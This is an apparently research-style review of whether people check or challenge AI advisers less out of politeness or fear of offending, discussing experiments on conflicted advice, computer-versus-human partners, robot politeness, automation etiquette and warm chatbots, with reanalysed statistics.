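Doctors' reactions probably vary too. The American Medical Association, in *Second opinions are a good idea—but there are caveats*, warns that physicians might feel that patients are questioning their judgement. Cedars-Sinai, which sells second opinions, tells patients that most doctors support them. Advisers can also react without showing offence. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available, especially if they knew it would be poor. So a client who hesitates to reveal a check may be acting sensibly. Spassova recommends that clients who consult an AI not tell their advisers.

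### What would have to be true of an assistant

An AI assistant has no booking to lose if a user checks its advice. Insinuation anxiety could affect users only if the assistant could take offence, or if they reacted as though it could.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people want chatbots to apologise, reports that about 66% of the coded replies described AI as lacking human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or agency. MIT Sloan reports research by Eric So and colleagues in which people were more likely to seek professional advice from AI when they were embarrassed because, as So puts it, "the model doesn't judge them". An adviser that cannot think badly of a user for running up credit-card debt seems unlikely to be hurt by the user's doubts. Still, people may feel rude contradicting even someone they regard as endlessly forgiving.

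Such statements don't settle the matter if, as Nass and his colleagues held, people are polite to machines without noticing. How people behave around machines is better evidence, but it is mixed. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in experiments that people will give plainly wrong answers to agree with a group. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises later versions that used robots as the group. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues did. Vollmer and colleagues found that children went along with the robots but adults tended to resist. Group pressure differs from fear of insulting one adviser, but these results give little reason to assume that machines put adults under the same social pressure that people do.

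For users to hesitate in the same way, checking the assistant must also seem like an accusation. The patients worried about implying that a doctor was biased, which is worse than implying that he had got a fact wrong. A user who corrects "elephants" to "dolphins" implies only that the assistant made a mistake. People may also be less likely to suspect machines of hidden motives. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found that people distrust human experts who never change their advice, because they seem biased, and those who do change it, because they seem ignorant. Compliance recovered substantially when the adviser was an algorithm. If that is because people see algorithms as less biased, disagreeing with one is less likely to imply an accusation of bias. An assistant that earns its owner a commission would be more like the doctor with the referral fee.

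Finally, insinuation anxiety depends on the adviser finding out that their advice was rejected. A patient who declines a clinical trial must normally tell the doctor, whereas a user can thank an assistant and then ignore its advice. Insinuation anxiety could therefore more easily explain why users don't challenge an assistant than why they accept its errors.

Worries about other people may matter more than worries about the machine, and they can lead people to reject its advice rather than accept it unchecked. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that concern about how others would see them led people to disregard AI advice and perform worse, even though no money depended on anyone's opinion.

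### The nearest tests with AI advisers

In published experiments, researchers don't seem to have asked users whether they worry about appearing to accuse an AI adviser. The closest experiment is in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees, so one was certain to pay more. Some participants received advice from a chatbot instructed to promote either the better fund or the worse one.

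Some investors took advice from a chatbot provided by "their bank", played by another participant who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. Others took advice from a human participant who earned a commission on the same terms.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap in percentage points |
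|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues had predicted that knowing about the bank's interest would make investors more sceptical of the chatbot, but the chatbot's influence did not weaken. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) contains a similar result from shopping. When a chatbot pushed sponsored products, labelling them "Sponsored" and warning participants about the promotion only slightly reduced how often they chose those products, to 55.5%. About 20% would have chosen one by chance.

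Insinuation anxiety could produce a flat result by offsetting a loss of trust, as it may have done in the first medical experiment. The result would also be flat if investors ignored the disclosure or found the chatbot's arguments convincing anyway. The investment experiment did not measure insinuation anxiety, and it had no human adviser without a disclosed commission, so it cannot show whether disclosure works differently for people and machines. Investors also seem to have learned of the bank's interest from the experiment's instructions, not from the chatbot, much as patients learned of the doctor's interest from the receptionist's sheet, which worried them less than the doctor's own admission. Indifference to the disclosure is a simpler explanation than insinuation anxiety offsetting a loss of trust.

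Investors followed the human advisers less than the chatbot, even though the humans could take offence and stood to lose money if ignored. This is a further problem for the politeness explanation, because if fear of giving offence were the main reason for following advice, investors should have followed the humans more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the same pattern with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

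Greater trust in AI advisers could mask the effect of such a fear. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed with a human or AI adviser how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 4.35 for the humans), but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly. Greater trust in the AI could have offset greater social pressure from the human. But the amounts could also have been similar because both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same donation when they named one, about £36, and because over a third of the participants who talked to a human did not believe they were talking to one.

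A direct test would have human and AI advisers offer the same advice and vary whether participants learned of a conflict of interest from the adviser, from a third party or not at all. It would measure trust and insinuation anxiety separately, and let participants question the adviser or look up the answer before deciding. If insinuation anxiety carries over to AI assistants, then among people who trust an assistant equally, those who learn of the conflict from the assistant should challenge it less than those who read the same facts in a separate notice. If it doesn't, that difference should appear only with the human adviser.

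## Disagreeing with a machine compared with disagreeing with a person

People might also find a machine easier to question than a person. If they hold back with each other to spare feelings, they have less reason to hold back with a chatbot, which has none, and can ask it "are you sure?" as often as they like.

Challenging a person risks offending them and looking foolish. Both risks should be lower with a chatbot. The user who half remembered dolphins might have been wrong, and would have needed even more courage to raise them with a zoologist at dinner. The fear of looking foolish also stops people from asking naive questions or admitting that they didn't follow an explanation the first time.

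### The same partner, described as a computer or a person

Several researchers have tested this by keeping a partner's behaviour the same and changing only what they told participants about it. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss a survival puzzle by text. The students imagined their plane had crashed in a desert and ranked 12 salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a litre of water, by importance. They then typed a comment on each item to a partner who had ranked the items differently. Some students believed the partner was a computer program, and others believed it was a student in the next room. The replies came from the same script in both cases.

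Students' comments averaged 34.9 words to the supposed person and 27.9 to the supposed computer. The difference was larger for remarks that affected the relationship by being friendly, pushing the partner, giving way or showing hostility. Students made 11.9 of these per conversation with the supposed person, about one per comment, and 2.8 with the supposed computer.

A sceptical user of an assistant would need to make some of those remarks. "You're wrong" counted as hostile, and "Why did you pick this one fourth?" counted as giving way, because it deferred to the partner's view. Students gave way more often to the supposed person, but also pushed back with more advice and commands. The overall difference in hostile remarks just missed significance, but assertive students made nearly three on average when a bossy partner was supposedly human, and stayed calm when the same messages supposedly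 came from a computer.

The students were less argumentative with a computer as well as less friendly, which counts against the idea that machines free people to disagree. Assertive and unassertive students also behaved much alike with the computer, but that was because the assertive ones said less, so the result is little encouragement for shy users. The students may have seen no point in arguing with a program in 2003, since it was unlikely to understand them. People have more reason to ask an assistant why it ranked the flashlight fourth if it can explain. Shechtman and Horowitz also didn't report how far students moved toward the partner's rankings, so those who said little to the computer may have ignored its advice.

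The partners in the desert puzzle were equals, but *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) gave the partner some power by staging a job interview. Forty students answered ten questions, recorded in a voice distorted enough to pass for either a person or a machine, and then learned whether they had got the imaginary job. They smiled during 13% of their answers to the supposed person and 8% of their answers to the supposed computer. They also kept talking to fill a silence more often with the person (47%) than with the computer (28%).

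Yet the students' ratings of the interviewer didn't differ reliably between the "human" and "computer" labels. Students whom the computer had rejected tended to rate it as less intelligent and less objective, as if a machine's verdict were easier to dismiss, but this result wasn't statistically significant. Aharoni and Fridlund also recorded signs of politeness such as "thank you", but dropped them from the analysis because the scores were too unevenly distributed. Many students doubted that the "human" interviewer was human, which may have reduced the differences.

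*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) measured fear of looking bad, which neither experiment above did. Participants had a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. The researchers told some of them that artificial intelligence ran the character and others that a person in another room was operating it. Regardless of what participants were told, a person actually operated it in some of the interviews. Among the 154 people in the analysis, those who believed a computer ran the character scored lower on fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6) and on trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). What actually ran the character made no difference to either score. One participant, explaining why they had shared personal things, said that "a human being would be judgmental".

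The drop in fear was modest. The paper reports 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. This is still the best evidence that machines reduce the second risk, looking foolish. But it comes from questionnaires and from people talking about their own sleep and moods, subjects on which they were the experts. To dispute an assistant's facts, people must also believe they might know better than it does, and they can feel unjudged without believing that.

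### How people contradict robots

A group at Bielefeld University in Germany has studied disagreement more directly. Other researchers cite its work as evidence both that people save a robot's face and that they are blunt with machines, so the studies should be considered separately.

*Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment. Forty people answered awkward questions designed to draw the answer "no", from both a robot and a human. They used more indirect politeness when they said no to the human. A conference abstract, *Analysis of indirectness in disconfirming answers towards humans and robots* (Lachenmaier, Lumer and colleagues, 2023), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. A humanoid robot called Furhat pretended to test the German of native speakers, gave them absurdly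 bad marks and asked for feedback. The study leader then asked the same questions again. In the preliminary analysis, people answered the robot more directly, with fewer hedges and delays.

Lumer and colleagues see this as evidence against the theory that people are mindlessly polite to machines. It also seems to conflict with the Stanford result, in which students were kinder to the computer that asked about its own work. But the Stanford computer had praised itself and marked most answers correct, while Furhat had just told fluent speakers that their German was poor, so annoyance could explain their bluntness. People may also have been gentler with the study leader because the leader was partly responsible for the silly test, or because they were answering for the second time and had already had a chance to soften their words. An assistant that opens with "Amazing question!" doesn't provoke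 users this way, and they may be more reluctant to contradict it.

The experiment also concerns how people say no, not how often. It doesn't report how many people disagreed privately but said yes, which is the figure needed to assess the politeness claim.

This experiment makes the two ways of citing the group easier to reconcile. Lachenmaier and colleagues, in the paper with the king of France, cite the group as evidence that people save face even with robots. That is compatible with people doing so less with robots than with other people, but it leaves out this difference, which is the main finding. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), by contrast, write in *Talking Past the Machine* that users soften their words for people and are more direct with AI. They credit this to a different study by the group, in which the researchers didn't observe anyone contradicting a robot.

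*Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people about how polite they expected robots to be. Thirteen mentioned that a robot lacks feelings or empathy, and most saw its manners as the work of programmers or companies. One pointed out that a programmer could make a robot act offended even though it had no face to lose. These answers suggest that people see no reason, on reflection, to spare a robot's feelings, though they may still do so in practice.

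The group also has a theoretical reason to expect bluntness. *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2022), a questionnaire study, found that people see themselves as having more power over a robot than over another person, and as more distant from it. The conference abstract concludes that contradicting a robot should threaten face less. But greater distance increases the threat in Brown and Levinson's formula, so the conclusion holds only if the drop in the other party's power outweighs the rise in distance, or if people grant the robot little face to begin with.

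*Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?* (Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on requests. Thirteen people assembled a shelf, seven with a robot arm that a hidden operator controlled and the rest with each other. People gave the arm more direct commands than they gave human partners, but also more stock polite requests such as "can you give it to me?" They asked human partners for information more often, just as people in the desert puzzle put more questions to a partner they took to be human. Here, though, the partners also behaved differently, and the arm could build only part of the shelf.

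People sometimes find it hard to refuse a robot. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that had shown human-like emotion when an egg dropped later asked participants whether it had got the job. They were very reluctant to say no, and at least nine seemed unsure how to answer and tried to change the responses available to them. One woman agreed to the robot's face but gave the job to a different robot in the questionnaire afterwards. She is only one person, but the politeness claim predicts this difference between what people tell a machine and how they judge it in private. The researchers suspected that people feared seeing the robot distressed again. If so, people's willingness to disagree depends mainly on whether the machine seems likely to be hurt, which designers control. Most assistants don't plead for anything, and a factual correction gives them less reason to seem upset than being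 refused a job.

### Whether politeness wears off

Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), as cited by Mitiaeva and Xiao, found that politeness toward AI declines over the course of an interaction, and faster than it does between people.

If courtesy were the main thing keeping users from challenging an assistant, they should challenge it more as they become less polite over a conversation. A drop in politeness doesn't by itself show that they do. A user may leave "please" out of the tenth request simply to save typing and still feel awkward about saying that the ninth answer was wrong. The user may also trust the assistant more by then if the first nine answers looked good. Researchers could test this by planting wrong answers early and late in a conversation and comparing how often users challenge them, among users who are equally sure that something is wrong.

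Social pressure may also depend on the assistant's form. Gratch and colleagues mention work by Vardoulakis in which patients became more concerned about giving socially acceptable answers the longer they interacted with a virtual human, but less concerned the longer they used a text-based system. If that holds for today's assistants, social pressure would ease during a typed chat and grow with an assistant that has a face.

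Mitiaeva and Xiao's own study is much larger, covering 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. They used software to count politeness markers in every message, including those that soften it (hedges, thanks, apologies, "please" and indirect requests). Users softened their messages more than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT used more emotional language. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that users remain socially careful with a machine that produces warmth without tact. But the difference in softening was tiny, with an effect size of 0.04 on a scale that runs to 1. For pairs of people chatting as equals it was 0.09, so users and ChatGPT differed less consistently than two people with the same role did.

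The two sets of conversations are also hard to compare. In one, users brought ChatGPT their own requests. In the other, two people chatted about topics after both had been given background reading, such as extracts from Wikipedia and Reddit. Someone asking for a letter to be rewritten has a reason to say "please", whether to a person or a machine, that someone chatting about superhero films lacks. Mitiaeva and Xiao recognised this problem, so they compared the two speakers within each set instead of comparing politeness between the sets. Their figures therefore can't show whether people are politer to ChatGPT or to each other. They also included only GPT models and only conversations of at least seven turns, which leaves out users who thank the assistant for a wrong answer and leave after one exchange.

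The study also does not count how often users challenge an answer. The closest marker is negation, which the analysis groups with greetings, titles and questions. Its measure of "alignment" compares the wording and emotional tone of neighbouring messages, so a user who writes "no, elephants were not the first animals to recognise themselves" could be repeating many of the answer's words while rejecting it.

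One result was that more softening in a message between people went with closer alignment in the next turn, but in conversations with ChatGPT it went with less. Perhaps a hedged answer from an assistant prompts users to push back, while a hedged remark from a person prompts them to be tactful. Or perhaps ChatGPT apologises most when a conversation has already gone wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the replies.

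### Having a doubt and voicing it

How often users challenge an adviser depends on both doubt and frankness. If *E* is the number of wrong answers, *d* the share that the user doubts and *s* the share of those doubts that the user voices, the number of open challenges is

$$C = E \times d \times s$$

A machine that nobody fears offending should raise *s*. It may also lower *d*, since in the experiments described earlier people followed AI advisers more readily than human ones. With invented numbers, the two effects could work out like this:

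| | Human adviser | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Doubted by the user | 40 | 20 |
| Share of doubts voiced | 50% | 80% |
| Open challenges | 20 | 16 |

In this example, users lose most of their inhibitions with the chatbot, but they challenge it less often than they challenge a person because they have half as many doubts. Someone who counted only the challenges might wrongly blame politeness. In the table, users would have to doubt more than 25 of the chatbot's 100 errors before their greater frankness led them to challenge it more often than they challenge a person.

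Lower embarrassment should help most with re-queries. People who would never ask a lecturer to explain something a third time can keep asking a chatbot for a simpler explanation. Sometimes this exposes a mistake by luck, as when the assistant names elephants the first time and dolphins the second, which gives the user a reason for doubt they did not have before. But many naive questions build on the first answer instead of testing it. A user can ask without embarrassment why elephants were the first to recognise themselves and still get no closer to learning that it was dolphins.

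People may also have less reason to argue with a machine. They correct a colleague partly so that the colleague won't repeat the mistake, and partly to win the point. Both motives are weaker with a chatbot, which may not remember the correction tomorrow and whose opinion of them matters little. This would explain why the assertive students in the desert puzzle argued with a bossy person but not with a bossy computer. It also fits Corti and Gillespie's finding that people start fewer repairs with a machine. If so, users stay silent because they gain little by speaking up, and those who care about the facts can still look them up.

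Some people are not courteous to machines at all. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), who studied how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment and found that the systems tended to deflect it or reply with bland politeness. Users who send such messages are plainly not worried about the machine's face, so politeness toward machines is not universal. But this shows little about whether users check answers, because a user can insult an assistant and then copy its answer into an essay unchecked.

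The experiments suggest that people feel less judged by a machine and contradict it more plainly. They don't show that people contradict it more often, and people seem to have done so less often in the desert puzzle, the experiment most like an argument. For most users of a typed chatbot, fear of giving offence is therefore a weaker explanation for silence than a lack of doubt or interest in arguing. It is more plausible when the machine seems able to suffer, as the robot that asked for a job did.

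## Polite and rude automation, from flight simulators to chatbots

Machines can also be polite or rude to their users. Designers decide whether an assistant interrupts people, thanks them or blames them for mistakes, and researchers call this the etiquette of the machine. It is different from the user's own politeness, and designs meant to encourage users to be polite don't always work. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) mentions research in which people who had to wake a voice assistant with "Please" instead of "Hey" behaved less politely.

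If users return a machine's courtesy, they may check a polite assistant less. Experiments on machine etiquette test only part of this idea, because they measured how well people performed with a polite or rude machine but not how polite people were to it.

### Patience in a flight simulator

In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) put 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the engines. When the software detected a possible fault, it displayed a message about which engine readings to check. Its advice was right for 8 out of 10 faults in one condition and 6 out of 10 in another.

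"Polite" here meant patient. The polite version gave a five-second warning before its advice, offered no advice if the participant was already looking at the readings, and waited for one step to end before suggesting the next. The rude version interrupted without warning and hurried participants. One participant said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me".

Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable and when it was polite. They did almost as well with polite software that was right 60% of the time as with rude software that was right 80% of the time, and their trust followed the same pattern. The difference between those two conditions was not significant, but with only 16 participants, this is weak evidence that they were equal.

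People diagnosed more faults correctly with the polite 60% version than with the rude 60% version, so their extra trust in the polite one doesn't seem to have made them accept bad advice. The messages also told people to check the engine readings, which is easier without interruptions. Parasuraman and Miller tried to rule out distraction as the explanation by giving four more people general reminders instead of specific instructions. Badly timed reminders did no significant harm, but four people are too few to rule it out.

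Parasuraman and Miller also saw bad etiquette in the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its satellite signal when an antenna cable frayed, and the navigation system did not make the failure obvious. A human navigator would have mentioned it, so the crew took silence to mean all was well. If good etiquette includes announcing failures, a polite machine should lead users to check it more when it needs checking.

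### Better results with a rude machine

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) reports that later studies had mixed success in repeating the effect on trust. (Hallucinations are false statements that a chatbot makes up.) Among these studies it lists Spain and Madhavan's *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence* (2009) and Yang and Dorneich's 2018 study of etiquette in tutoring software. The tutoring software improved students' motivation, confidence and performance when it matched its style of feedback to their needs and frustration. But the comparison was with feedback whose style changed at random, so the result supports well-timed tact and is only weak evidence on whether politeness works better than rudeness.

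De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), a team that included Parasuraman, reported an early reversal in *Could you be a little nicer?*. They had 14 people send unmanned vehicles to rescue sites in a firefighting simulation while a friendly or rude voice gave advice. Participants were more accurate with the rude voice. Their answers to questions during the task also showed that they were least aware of what was going on when the voice was friendly and the advice only 60% reliable. One would expect this if politeness made people less watchful, but the results were preliminary and the sample was tiny.

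Guyton, Pak and Rovira (2023) found in *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality* that bad etiquette made people rely on automation more. Guyton's master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (2021), appears to describe the same experiment. Some of the 204 students played taxi dispatchers, who had ten seconds to find the closest taxi and customer on a map. The others did the same task as battlefield commanders, matching friendly units with enemy ones. Software listed the possible pairs, either in random order or with the best first.

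The software's wording was polite or rude only in the feedback it gave after each choice. A polite message might read "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up". After a mistake, the rude version displayed messages in red such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

When the list put the best pair first, students who received rude feedback chose correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for those who received polite feedback. The rude-feedback group also reported relying on the software more (59.8 out of 100, against 53). Across both kinds of list, students who received rude feedback were less confident that they could manage without the software (62.8 against 66.7). With the random list, etiquette made no significant difference to accuracy.

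One explanation is that blame made the students doubt themselves, so they relied more on the software. In that case, rudeness would discourage checking for a reason unrelated to sparing the software's feelings. Relying on the software worked because its list was usually right. A student who always took the top pair would have scored 80% in the reliable rounds and 60% in the others. With worse advice, the same habit would have hurt their scores.

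Another explanation is that the rude messages kept students alert, which the red text alone may have done. The statistics also make the effect look more certain than it is, because the analysis treated each student's rounds as if they came from different people. Rude feedback improved accuracy in the taxi game (68.9% against 64.3%) but not in the battlefield setting, where it only made the task feel harder.

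### A chatbot that was wrong 30% of the time

Guyton's result led to the prediction that if a neutral or rude tone makes people rely on a machine, a polite tone from a chatbot should make them more cautious. Pak and colleagues reasoned that even a neutral answer can threaten a reader's face, because nothing in it softens the implication that the reader is uninformed.

In one experiment, 196 students answered 30 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, history and psychology. Seventy-six had no help, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. The chatbot was a simulation that displayed prewritten answers one word at a time. For each student who had it, 21 answers were true and 9, chosen at random, were false. Each false answer matched one of the question's four options.

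For example, one question asked who designed Hearst Castle in California. The true answer named the architect Julia Morgan, and the false one named an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. After reading an answer, students rated the chatbot and their trust in it, chose an option and immediately learned whether they were right.

Students without a chatbot got 39% of the questions right, compared with 68% for the neutral group and 69% for the polite group. The published rate of choosing false answers was 0.25 in the neutral group and 0.20 in the polite group. The polite group found the quiz more mentally demanding (4.71 against 3.75), but the groups did not differ significantly on a separate question about effort. Trust did not differ significantly either, at 5.69 for the polite chatbot and 6.03 for the neutral one.

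The experiment concerns step 5 of the politeness claim, accepting errors. The question was already typed into the chatbot, so students had no real chance to argue with it, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked things up. A student who rejected a false answer may have already known it was false.

### How many false answers the students believed

The quiz scores are too high for a rate of 0.25 to mean that students rejected three quarters of the false answers. If the polite group had accepted 62% of the 21 true answers, which is the published rate, and 20% of the 9 false ones, the true answers would have given them 13.0 correct choices. Finding the right option every time they rejected a false answer would have added only 7.2, for a total of 20.2 out of 30, or 67%. They actually scored 69%, and they are unlikely to have found the right option every time, because students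 working alone got most questions wrong.

If the published rates are shares of all 30 questions, the numbers are consistent, and the polite group accepted 6 of the 9 false answers (0.20 × 30 = 6).

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False answers accepted, as published | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| False answers accepted, out of 9 | 7.5 (83%) | 6.0 (67%) |
| True answers accepted, as published | 0.64 | 0.62 |
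| True answers accepted, out of 21 | 19.2 (91%) | 18.6 (89%) |

On this reading, the polite wording had a larger effect than the published rates suggest, and students were much more gullible. The difference in false answers remains statistically significant because the correction multiplies every student's rate by the same number. The difference in true answers was not significant.

### Sensitivity and bias

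People can accept fewer false answers by getting better at spotting them or by becoming more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these. Let *H* be the share of true answers that someone accepts (hits) and *F* the share of false answers that they accept (false alarms). Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is 0 for someone who accepts true and false answers equally often. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who leans toward accepting and positive for someone who leans toward rejecting.

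How much bias is acceptable depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to people correcting AI output, and treats overreliance as a standard for accepting answers that is too lenient for the stakes. For example, accepting nine answers in ten may be reasonable in a pub quiz but reckless when the answers are drug doses.

For comparison, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made judgements with AI advice, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. When the advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. The scores below are rough because they come from group averages rather than individual answers.

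| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity, *d*′ | Bias, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the neutral chatbot | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Students with the polite chatbot | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |
| People whose first judgement the AI contradicted | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |

The people in the last row were about as bad at telling good advice from bad as the students with the neutral chatbot, but they rejected most of the advice, while the students tended to accept it. One likely reason is that they already had their own answer to defend, while the students were mostly guessing. The polite group was better at telling true answers from false ones, though it still believed two-thirds of the false answers.

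Pak and colleagues reported different measures, A′ for sensitivity and B″ for bias, which don't assume a normal curve. A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and the published averages were 0.79 for the neutral group and 0.80 for the polite one. These averages match what the formulas give when hits and false alarms are each divided by all 30 questions, which makes them misleading. A student who accepted every answer would have a "hit rate" of 0.70, a "false-alarm rate" of 0.30 and an A′ of 0.79, the same as the neutral group's average. With the corrected rates, A′ is about 0.64 for the neutral group and 0.73 for the polite one.

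The published bias scores have the same problem. B″ was 0.10 for the neutral group and 0.20 for the polite one, where positive numbers mean caution. The corrected scores are about −0.28 and −0.37, so both groups leaned toward believing the chatbot. The polite group leaned slightly further than the neutral group by B″, but less by *c*. It is therefore doubtful that politeness made students more cautious in general, though the conclusion that they became better at spotting false answers looks stronger than it did in the original analysis.

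### Courtesy or odd wording

It is less clear that courtesy was the reason. The researchers made the polite answers by having a chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with politeness markers. In one example, they also asked for a less conversational, more encyclopedic style. Some of the rewritten answers were strange. The true answer about Hearst Castle began "With respect, Julia Morgan", although "with respect" usually introduces a disagreement. The false one ended with the suggestion that Fabbroni's forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry".

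Readers who stumble over a phrase like that may slow down and read the rest more carefully, which would explain why the polite group found the quiz more demanding. The rewriting may also have affected true and false answers differently. In the Hearst Castle example, only the false answer mentions further inquiry, which could lead readers to doubt it. If the rewriting generally made false answers sound stranger than true ones, students could have become better at spotting them even if they didn't notice the courtesy.

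The students also may not have found the answers polite. Pak and colleagues checked the wording by asking the chatbot which politeness markers it had used, and they report no politeness ratings from students. Students who did notice the courtesy may have found it insincere. *Polite But Boring?* describes research on exercise robots in which people found the polite ones friendly but sometimes disingenuous.

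Pak and colleagues thought it unlikely that the polite style was simply new to the students, because each answer contained only two politeness markers. But two markers can stand out in a 75-word paragraph, particularly when one is out of place. Novelty should also wear off over 30 questions, so comparing the first ten with the last ten would help show whether it mattered.

Some evidence suggests that odd advice makes people more careful. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. One style included deliberate absurdities and another was plausible but misleading. Both modestly improved accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues attribute this to "motivated scrutiny", in which people who notice that advice is unreliable look harder at the claim itself. Each style came with its own five claims,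 so the claims may explain some of the differences between styles.

The quiz provides little support for the idea that neutral answers undermine people's confidence. Students in the two chatbot groups rated their own knowledge almost the same, at 2.65 with the neutral chatbot and 2.73 with the polite one. However, they gave these ratings before seeing each answer, so a brief loss of confidence after reading one could have gone unnoticed.

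A better experiment would add a third chatbot whose answers were just as awkward but contained no courtesies. If its users spotted as many false answers as users of the polite chatbot, the awkwardness would be the likely cause. Having people rate how polite and how natural each answer sounded would also help, as would including polite answers that read as smoothly as a current assistant's.

### Whether people check a polite machine less

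These experiments count against a general rule that people are less critical of a politer machine. The chatbot quiz is the closest test, and its polite group accepted fewer false answers. Even if awkward wording caused the whole difference, any harm from politeness was too small to cancel it out.

But "polite" meant something different in nearly every experiment. The patient software in the flight simulator left people free to work, while the polite taxi software praised them. The polite quiz answers were formal and deferential, which in Brown and Levinson's terms keeps a distance from the reader. A compliment such as "Amazing question!" reduces that distance, and Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a wrong chatbot when it was warm than when it was neutral. Formal courtesy may therefore not have this effect, though nobody seems to have compared it with warmth in the same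 experiment.

Making an assistant blunter is also a poor way to get people to check it. In Guyton's experiment, students relied more on the software that scolded them, and a user who feels incompetent is unlikely to trust their own memory over the assistant's answer.

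## A warm chatbot and a browser that recorded fact-checking

Nobody recorded whether students looked anything up during the quiz with the polite chatbot. In their own study, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages participants opened. Their study is the closest published test of whether an assistant's manner changes how much people check it.

In the study, 199 people aged 19 to 78, recruited online, each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The questions were hard because sources disagree about the answers or because the wording is easy to misread. One was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads deadly diseases but doesn't eat people.

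The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Each answer was already on the screen when the page opened, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral or a warm chatbot for all six questions. The warm one gave the same information in the cheerful style of the elephant answer, with emojis and emotional language.

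A "Web Search" button below the chatbot opened Google results for the question. Participants could also send the chatbot messages, consult another AI tool or visit any other website. The extension recorded which pages they opened but not what they did there.

### More agreement, no clear drop in checking

The table shows the estimated effect of the chatbot's warmth on what people did with each question. An odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to take that action with the warm chatbot. The ratios and intervals are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

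| What the participant did | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.5 | .388 |
| Consulted another AI source | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.8 | .751 |
| Visited an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.1 | .502 |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 | 1.1 to 3.9 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.8 | .057 |
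| Chose the right option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.3 | .347 |

Warmth had no detectable effect on any kind of checking, but people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. The coefficient of 0.72 is a difference in the logarithm of the odds, so the odds ratio is

$$e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$$

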